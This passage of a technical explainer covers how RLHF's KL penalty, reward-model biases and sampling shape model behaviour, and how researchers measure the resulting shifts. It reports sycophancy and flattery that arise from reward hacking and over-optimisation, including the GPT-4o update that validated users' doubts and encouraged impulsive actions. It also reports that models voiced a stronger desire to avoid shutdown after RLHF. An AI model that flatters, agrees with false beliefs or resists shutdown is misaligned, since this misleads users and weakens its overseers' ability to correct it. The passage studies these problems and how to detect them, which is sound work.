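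Korbak and colleagues make the stronger claim that the penalty explains how RLHF preserves a model's fluency and diversity. This is true when β is large compared with the differences in reward. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a small model that learned to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model eventually gave only one correct route for each pair of points. Adding the penalty preserved many routes but led to more mistakes on the training pairs. The researchers conclude that this trade of accuracy for variety is worthwhile only if the starting model is already fairly capable.

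GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the opposite case, where β is so small that slight differences in reward determine which outputs dominate. The penalty preserves more variety than no penalty, but at the settings they describe, the difference may not be noticeable. It also can't create variety that the starting model lacked, and it can concentrate learning on ways of reasoning that already dominate. *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, addresses this last problem by adjusting the distribution that the penalty compares the model with. It keeps the penalty because removing it could let the model exploit flaws in the reward.

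### Where training departs from the formula

The formula does not explain every collapse. In the task of choosing 1 or 2, both answers earned the same reward, so their ratio should have stayed at its starting value. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model, but some settled on 2, which is not the optimum for any value of β.

The result about models that miss the optimum helps explain this. Suppose the optimum is two-thirds A and one-third B. A model that gives only A falls short by β × ln 1.5, or 0.0004 when β is 0.001, and a model that gives only B falls short by 0.0011. These losses are tiny compared with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, so the penalty does little to move a collapsed model back towards the optimum.

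Training can also push a model towards collapse on the way. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how probabilities change when a model climbs towards a higher average reward in small steps. Without a penalty, the ratio between two answers changes according to

rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. In the example where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, the average is 0.9 and both correct answers are 0.1 above it. The two terms are 0.06 and 0.03, so A pulls further ahead of B although the rewards are equal. The push weakens as C disappears, because the average approaches 1.

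Sinha and colleagues argue that this makes collapse inevitable and that a KL penalty opposes collapse without preventing it. Exact training with a penalty has a single optimum, where A is still only twice as probable as B, so their claim is too strong for that case. It is more plausible for real training with a small β. Their remedy divides each reward by how often the answer appears in a batch of attempts. On three sets of puzzles with many valid answers, this raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. The method needs a way to tell when two attempts give the same answer, which is much harder in open conversation than in a puzzle.

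Chance adds to the problem because real training estimates each update from a sample of answers. Once every answer a model gives is correct, an exact update would leave their probabilities unchanged. But in the basic algorithm that Wang and colleagues studied, sampling a correct answer makes it slightly more likely to be sampled again. They proved that without a penalty, variety can't be expected to recover in this situation and tends to decline. This drift could also explain the runs that settled on 2.

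Sampling also limits what training can find. If a behaviour appears in one answer in a million and earns a reward 1 point higher than anything else, the formula gives it a probability of over 99% when β is 0.05. But 30,000 answers sampled near the start of training have only about a 3% chance of including the behaviour, and training can't reward an answer that the model never gives. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps, often well before the model reaches the optimum. Both limits keep real models closer to their starting point than the formula predicts, though drift can reduce their variety more than it predicts.

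Finally, the formula assumes that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of those parameters that produces the target distribution. Each adjustment also affects answers to prompts that weren't in the training set. A model that learns to flatter people who ask about bread may start to flatter people who ask about taxes, even if the reward model would have given that flattery a low score.

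## Which features of an answer human feedback rewards

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more common, regardless of why they scored well. Its effects therefore depend on which features the reward model favours. Like a language model, a reward model can rely on deep or shallow patterns. For example, one that favours length will rank answers correctly only while longer answers are also better. RLHF can make that stop being true, because it trains the language model to produce whatever scores well, including long answers whose extra length adds nothing.

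### From choices to scores

In the bread example, flattery scored 1 and practical advice scored 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the flattery is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. Training estimates the score difference from people's choices. If 62% of people choose the flattery, the estimate is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

The recorded choices don't include people's reasons. The 62% might have liked the compliment, the greater length or the cheerful opening, and the reward model can fit their choices by tracking any of these. To find out which one it tracks, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

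### Length, tone and opening words

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) notes that format, length and even emojis can influence judgements of quality. The effect of length is hard to study because good answers, like the practical advice about bread, often need the extra length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for rewriting answers to isolate such cues. One is to write a vaguer version that touches on many topics without much detail. Another is to write a precise version that goes deeper into a single point at about the same length, so if a reward model prefers the vague version, length can't be the reason.

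In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested how tone affects a reward model trained on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, where people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful answer. Rewriting the texts to sound more positive made the reward model more likely to disagree with the human choice, so its scores depended partly on tone.

Qi and colleagues tested how much of each answer a reward model needs in its training data. They trained reward models on pairs of answers, keeping only the beginning of each answer, and measured how often the models picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.85% with whole answers, 76.35% with the first 40% of each answer, and 69.92% with the first quarter. On a second dataset, keeping only the first half of each answer raised accuracy from 65.96% to 72.16%.

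The opening of an answer isn't necessarily a shallow cue. In an example from Qi and colleagues, two answers to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger each state their conclusion in the first sentence, so a reader can tell which is right without going further. But a reward model that judges answers by their openings would miss a mistake in the last paragraph. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened answers may improve test scores while moving models further from what people value. Pairs of answers with the same opening and different endings would better test whether a reward model takes the ending into account.

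### Familiar phrasing

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional answers typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, and treat the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = true usefulness + α × ln π_ref(y | x)

If α is positive, people prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and found that the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. For each standard deviation increase in the difference in typicality, the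 odds in favour of the more typical answer rose by more than 40%.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in usefulness, since a clear, well-organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts. Zhang and colleagues also looked at four other datasets, where the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They present this as evidence about human raters, but GPT-4 made the judgements in one of those datasets and another mixes sources. Most of the datasets also lack separate correctness ratings, so the more typical answers might have been preferred because they were better.

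Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Two equally useful answers no longer keep their starting ratio, because the more common one pulls ahead.

The formula makes the effect look larger than the estimates imply. Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, we therefore have to divide their estimate of 0.57 by 100. If one answer starts out twice as likely as another equally useful one, it would become 2.08 times as likely when β is 0.1, and about 100 times as likely when β is 0.001.

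### Overused words

Chatbots are known for using words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more than people do. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether human feedback causes this. They had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the post-trained model used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and all but one of them more often than the human writers did.

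This comparison covers all of Llama's post-training, including SFT and the DPO stage that used human preferences. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment to test whether people prefer the overused words. They had the post-trained model write many versions of the same abstracts, then selected 30 pairs of similar length. In each pair, one version contained many of the overused words and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 judgements favoured the version with more of the words.

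The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they report it as highly significant. Their main test treats all the judgements as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but its reported significance comes from comparing the average preference with zero instead of with 50%, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply that the average was only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could be chance. The preference also reversed for pairs containing "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. In those pairs, only 46.6% chose the version with more overused words.

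If the preference is real, it could still have a large effect. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.1. At the optimum, this would multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by 2.6 when β is 0.1 and by about 15,000 when β is 0.01. Juzek and Ward cite earlier work on boldface and emojis in which subtle preferences in the training comparisons substantially changed a model's behaviour.

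A model can learn to repeat a phrase or story element by imitating examples, even if no rater has shown a preference for it. Many models' stories feature a lighthouse and a character called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier research that traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the covariance rule to show that RLHF increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief tend to score higher than answers that correct it. The paper then examines when human comparisons would produce such scores.

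Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them matter here. For each such pair, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average these log-odds over all the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes people's preferences, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

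Agreement can win most pairs and still earn a lower average reward than correction. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average log-odds for agreement are then 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about −0.09, so the reward would slightly favour correction.

To test real reward models, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, with wording such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

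The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt without telling the model whether to agree, and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on the size of the score differences and on which prompts developers use.

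Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They didn't test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of judgement.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

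A hypothetical example shows how a minor signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 3 points lower on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

Users in small-scale tests seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but preliminary. The update combined several changes, including one to memory, and OpenAI's account includes no results for a version without the new reward.

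### Biased judgements and mistaken scores

A reward model may score agreement highly because people prefer it, or because the model estimates their preferences inaccurately. More comparisons should reduce the estimation error but not people's preference for agreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that typicality bias can remain even when the reward model estimates people's preferences perfectly.

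The two problems are hard to separate in practice. Revel and colleagues found that their reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of pairs, even after training on the same dataset. Some of the human choices were doubtful, so the reward model was not necessarily wrong in all of these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training on the dataset, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. People may have chosen carelessly in those pairs, or the two models may share a bias. New human judgements of the disputed pairs would help to settle which.

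If the bias comes from people, developers can correct for it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from making sycophancy more common than it was in the starting model. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every agreeing answer when the user is wrong. The same calculation works for flattery. In the bread example, when β is 1, subtracting 0.80 from the flattering answer's score keeps that answer's probability at 0.10 instead of letting it rise to 0.20.

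This requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief, which is difficult if the answer does so only by omission. A language model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers get worse. Suppose only the practical advice in the bread example is useful. As the penalty weakens, the average score climbs from 0.25 to 0.99, but the share of useful answers rises from 30% to 38% and then falls to 2%.

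In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised answers against the smaller models, the scores the large model gave them rose at first and then fell.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* adds that a bad behaviour can become rarer under light optimisation and more common under heavy optimisation. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0, but 1% are charming and score 3. Under light optimisation, with β at 1, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 30%. Under heavier optimisation, with β at 0.2, it rises to more than 99%, and almost all of these are the charming ones. A developer who tested only the first setting might conclude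 that the reward discourages sycophancy.

### Finding the cues inside a model

Researchers can also estimate which features a reward model favours from its scores on existing answers. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in their dataset for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant. After the reward model was trained on this dataset, harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Before training, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points and eloquence raised it by 1.40. Training therefore led the model to favour harmlessness, one of the intended qualities, but eloquence still raised scores.

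These estimates depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and a feature outside the list could account for some of the effect. Rewriting an answer gives stronger evidence if the rewrite changes only the intended feature.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for what the language model itself had learned from feedback. In one experiment, they trained small models to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew exactly which words raised or lowered it. The reward was also shallow by design, because it added up the ratings of individual words and gave "great" the same credit in "not great".

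The researchers then compared the models' activations on sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used these comparisons to train a probe to estimate the reward each word would earn, and checked its estimates against the real word list. A large mismatch would suggest that the model had learned something other than the intended preference. The probe relied on features similar to those that GPT-4 independently judged relevant to the task. But a model trained on many film reviews may distinguish praise from criticism before any RLHF. Comparing the RLHF model with its base model would show how much the feedback had added.

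### Cues that people want

People may want some of these cues for their own sake. Familiar phrasing is easier to read, and many people enjoy a friendly tone. If an answer is meant partly to be pleasant, a reward model that gives higher scores to pleasant answers measures part of what makes the answer good.

This is a good defence of eloquence, but not of agreement with false beliefs. Someone who asks why their bread didn't rise may enjoy a compliment and still want to know how to test the yeast. Asking people again after they have acted on an answer is one way to tell whether it helped them or only pleased them. OpenAI moved towards this after the GPT-4o update. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

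Asking raters again won't settle disagreements about style, because people's tastes differ. Juzek and Ward point out that raters often live in the Global South, while most complaints about words like "delve" have come from the Global North. They suggest that developers could hire a more varied group of raters or rebalance the data afterwards, but they leave open whether developers should intervene at all.

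## How to measure the difference between two models' behaviour

A reward model that favours flattery gives us reason to expect more flattery after RLHF. To find out whether that happened, researchers have to compare the model's answers before and after training. They are looking for a behaviour shift, which is a difference between two models in how often they produce given kinds of output on the same prompts. A basic comparison has five steps:

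1. Choose a set of prompts and use it for both models.
2. Fix the sampling settings and the format of the prompts.
3. Sample many answers to each prompt from each checkpoint.
4. Apply measures chosen in advance.
5. Work out how much each result could vary by chance.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this pattern with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3. They used 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They set the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95, so the program chose each token from only the most probable ones, up to a total probability of 95%. The base model's recommended temperature is 1, but using a different temperature for that model would have mixed the effect of temperature with the effect of training. These settings remove many unlikely answers, so they are a poor choice for studying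 rare behaviours.

The prompt format is harder to match. Chat models are trained on text with markers that show who is speaking, while a base model's training data may contain few of them. Plain text puts the chat model at a disadvantage, and markers may do the same to the base model, so the comparison is worth running in both formats.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to calculate. Researchers instead sample answers from the tuned model and look up each answer's probability under both models. Let r be the starting model's probability for an answer divided by the tuned model's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three quantities that researchers can average over the samples:

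K1 = −ln r

K2 = ½ × (ln r)²

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

In the earlier bread example, fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the diagnosis (A), the advice (B) and the flattery (C) from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The estimators give these values:

| Answer | r | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 3 | −1.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
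| Average, weighted by the tuned model | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

K1 and K3 average to the true value of 0.35 nats, because the extra term in K3 averages to zero when r averages to 1. K2 is 28% too high here and is accurate only when the two models are very similar. K1 is negative for A and B, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative. K3 can't be negative, and its values here have a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.88 for K1.

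Schulman tried the estimators on pairs of bell curves and concluded that K3 appeared to be strictly better than K2. But K3 can do much worse than K1 on language models. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) tested both on a version of GPT-2 tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sampled answer to each of 512 prompts, K1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

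The problem arises when the tuned model hardly ever gives an answer that the starting model often gave. Suppose tuning cut B's probability from 0.3 to 0.0001. K3 for B would be about 2,990, but B would appear only once in 10,000 answers on average. About 90% of samples of 1,000 answers would contain no B and would underestimate the divergence by about 0.3 nats. A sample with one B would overestimate it by about 2.7 nats.

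Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, called Rao–Blackwellised after a theorem in statistics. At each point in a sampled answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, not only the one sampled. The estimator uses all these probabilities to calculate the exact divergence at that point, then adds up the results over the whole answer. Its estimates are never negative, and their standard deviation on the film reviews was 0.11.

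All these methods need both models' probabilities, which the developers of closed chatbots often don't provide. The answers must also be true samples from the tuned model. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that K3 no longer estimates the KL divergence if the tokens come from any other source. Answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p are unsuitable unless the researcher adjusts the probabilities to match those settings. It is simpler to draw a separate set at a temperature of 1 without top-p.

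An estimator that measures the divergence correctly on average can still make a bad training penalty, because training uses the penalty's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate is right. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 both as part of the reward and as a separate term in the training loss. Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without limiting the divergence. K3 in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every β they tried.

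K3 in the loss, a popular choice, was stable but less effective. With β at 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with K1 in the reward did 19% better on college science questions and 6% better on mathematics, in relative terms. Two developers who report the same β may therefore have applied quite different penalties, so we have to measure the divergence to know how far a finished model has moved.

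### Small divergences and rare behaviours

A small KL divergence is weak reassurance about rare behaviours. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the rate of a harmful behaviour from one answer in a million to one in a thousand, and scales all other answers down equally to make room. The divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats

In a million answers, the expected number of harmful ones would rise from 1 to 1,000. Suppose instead that a model learns to open every answer with "Certainly!", which it used to do once in a thousand answers. This harmless change adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the measured difference, which is more than a thousand times as much as the rise in harmful answers adds.

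The divergence limits how much the probability of a behaviour can change. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred would require at least 0.08 nats, so a measured divergence of 0.006 would rule it out on the prompts tested. But researchers usually report an average over prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. A divergence of 20 nats on one prompt in 10,000 adds only 0.002 to the average.

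Counting harmful answers directly also has limits, because it can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 0.3% of answers, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent answers is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no cases in 1,000 answers therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In general, if the sample contains no cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once requires about 3,000 answers.

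Comparing two rates is harder than estimating one. If a behaviour appears in 20 of the base model's 1,000 answers and 30 of the tuned model's 1,000, the observed rate is 1 percentage point higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points.

These calculations assume independent answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If each prompt has m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 16 answers to each of 60 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4, so the 960 answers carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. Adding prompts therefore usually helps more than adding answers to the same prompts.

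### Entropy and variety

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers:

H = −Σ p(y) × ln p(y)

Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. In the bread example, the base model's entropy is 0.90 nats and the tuned model's is 0.94. Entropy hardly changes, although flattery has become four times as common. Swapping the probabilities of A and C wouldn't change the entropy, because it doesn't depend on which answers are likely.

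Calculating the entropy over whole answers takes too much computation for real models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to sample answers and average the uncertainty about the next token at each position. This average depends heavily on wording, so a model that gives the same diagnosis in many phrasings can have high entropy.

Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. All three bread answers blame dead yeast, so if we group them by diagnosis, the semantic entropy is zero. Some versions also weight the groups by the probability of each sampled answer. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) averages each answer's log-probabilities over its tokens so that long answers don't distort the result.

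Karouzos and colleagues measure variety in wording, meaning and logical content separately. For wording, they count the distinct runs of one to five tokens in a set of answers, then divide by the number they would expect from random draws of the same length. This corrects for longer answers containing more distinct phrases, but a paraphrase still counts as new.

One way to measure how much answers differ in meaning is to use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers, so 0 means the answers are all alike. It can miss a small but crucial difference, such as an added "not".

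A classifier compares the logical content of answers by estimating whether each one entails or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the answers entail one another, near 1 if they are unrelated and above 1 if they tend to conflict. The classifier was trained on MNLI, a dataset in which McCoy and colleagues exposed misleading cues using HANS, so it may mistake shared words for agreement. It also compares sentences by position, so two answers could look different just because they list the same points in a different order.

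These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. Even if all the measures fell, we wouldn't know from them which answers had disappeared.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of distinct answers. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it in terms of the similarities between samples. For n answers, the calculation works like this:

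1. Rate the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1, put the ratings in a square table with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n.
2. Find the table's eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that summarise its structure. In this case they are never negative and add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues as if they were probabilities, and raise e to that power.

If answers within each group are identical and answers from different groups are unrelated, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of all the answers. For two identical answers and one unrelated answer, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. Their entropy is about 0.64, and its exponential is about 1.89.

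*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) uses a simple similarity scale for coloured shapes, with 1 for the same shape and colour, 0.5 for a match on only one of them, and 0 for no match. We could rate bread answers in the same way by diagnosis and tone. Three answers would then give these scores:

| Three sampled answers | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Two identical, one half similar to them | 0.79, 0.21, 0 | 1.67 |
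| Two identical, one unrelated | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.89 |
| All half similar to one another | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 2.38 |
| All unrelated | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |

The score can't exceed the number of answers, so both models need the same number of samples. With real text, the similarities usually come from an embedding model, and the score depends on which one is used. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore compares systems only under the same embedding model and scores each prompt separately before averaging.

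A good check is to repeat the analysis with a different measure of similarity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared the similarity of two answers from the same model with the similarity of answers from two people. The models' answers were more alike by 0.200 under one embedding model, 0.143 under another, and 0.141 under a measure based on shared four-character sequences. The direction was the same in all 13 languages, so the finding that a model's answers are more alike than different people's is more secure than any estimate of the size of the difference.

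### Counting named behaviours

General measures can show that a model's behaviour changed without showing whether the change matters. To judge that, researchers define a specific behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and have people or another model count how often each model does it. A good definition includes borderline cases, and the judges shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

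Language models used as judges have biases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of such judges in four languages, shows each pair of answers in both orders. When judging overall quality, the judges chose whichever answer was shown first both times in 16% of comparisons, and whichever was shown second both times in 5%. Showing both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts removes much of this bias. It doesn't remove a preference for length, and GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11 points more strongly than people did. Since fine-tuning often changes the length of answers, such a judge could rate one model's answers higher only because they are longer.

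Small error rates matter a great deal when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour appears in 0.1% of answers, and a judge catches 90% of real cases but also flags 1% of answers without it. The judge will flag about 1.09% of answers, and only one flag in twelve will be correct. If fine-tuning triples the behaviour's rate, the share of flagged answers rises only to 1.27%. People therefore need to read the flagged answers, along with a sample of the others to look for missed cases.

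### Tests that models write

Writing hundreds of test questions for each behaviour by hand is slow. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to write them. For many of the tests, one model wrote statements that someone with a given trait would or wouldn't agree with, and another filtered out the poor ones. The researchers then measured how likely the model under test was to agree with each statement. They produced 154 datasets, and human workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

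Because the questions were fixed, the researchers could use them to compare models with different amounts of RLHF. More RLHF made models express stronger political views on topics such as gun rights, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of what it will do in a long conversation or while carrying out a task.

Newer tools test conversations instead. Anthropic's *Bloom* (2025) starts from a written description of a behaviour. One model invents scenarios that might bring it out, another plays the user and any tools in the scenario, and a judge model scores the resulting transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic compared different judge models' scores with people's scores for 40 transcripts, and the best judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the human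 ranking.

Simulated conversations are closer to real use, but they make comparisons harder to control. *Bloom* can generate new scenarios for each run, so a fair comparison requires saving one set and using it for both models. Even then, the conversations diverge because the simulated user responds to what each model writes. The scenarios are also designed to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

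### Calibration

Fine-tuning can also change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

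Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions:

| Model | Confidence | Questions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0 |
| Base | 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 |
| Tuned | 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| Tuned | 70% | 40 | 27 (67.5%) | 2.5 points |

Both models get 75 questions right, so a test of accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The base model's calibration error is 0, and the tuned model's is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 10 percentage points, or 0.10.

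OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after RLHF.

The formula for the optimum suggests one reason. Suppose a base model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and these are also their chances of being right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, their average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. When β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the first answer's probability to 0.99. Giving the likelier answer nearly every time earns more reward, but the model's probabilities no longer match the answers' chances of being right.

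*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this picture. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on this measure, but reinforcement learning and writing out reasoning before the answer each made calibration worse.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make calibration worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models to state a confidence q along with each answer. They subtracted (q − 1)² from the reward if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time does best under this rule by stating 70%. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this version improved it without lowering accuracy. The results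 cover stated confidence on questions whose answers a program can check, so they don't show that chatbots are calibrated in open conversation.

### Comparing features inside two models

Every measure so far depends on choosing the right prompts or behaviours. Model diffing, which compares the insides of two models, can suggest behaviours that nobody thought to test. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

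A crosscoder learns one set of features and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. Each feature has a separate direction, or pattern of activation, for each model. If a feature's direction has about the same length in both models, they share the feature. If the direction's length is near zero in the base model, the feature seems to be new in the chat model.

That last inference can be wrong. Crosscoder training penalises using many features at once, and in the original method the penalty grows with the lengths of the directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this makes features that the base model already had look new. The penalty can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature. The crosscoder can also represent the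 same concept with one feature for the chat model and different ones for the base model.

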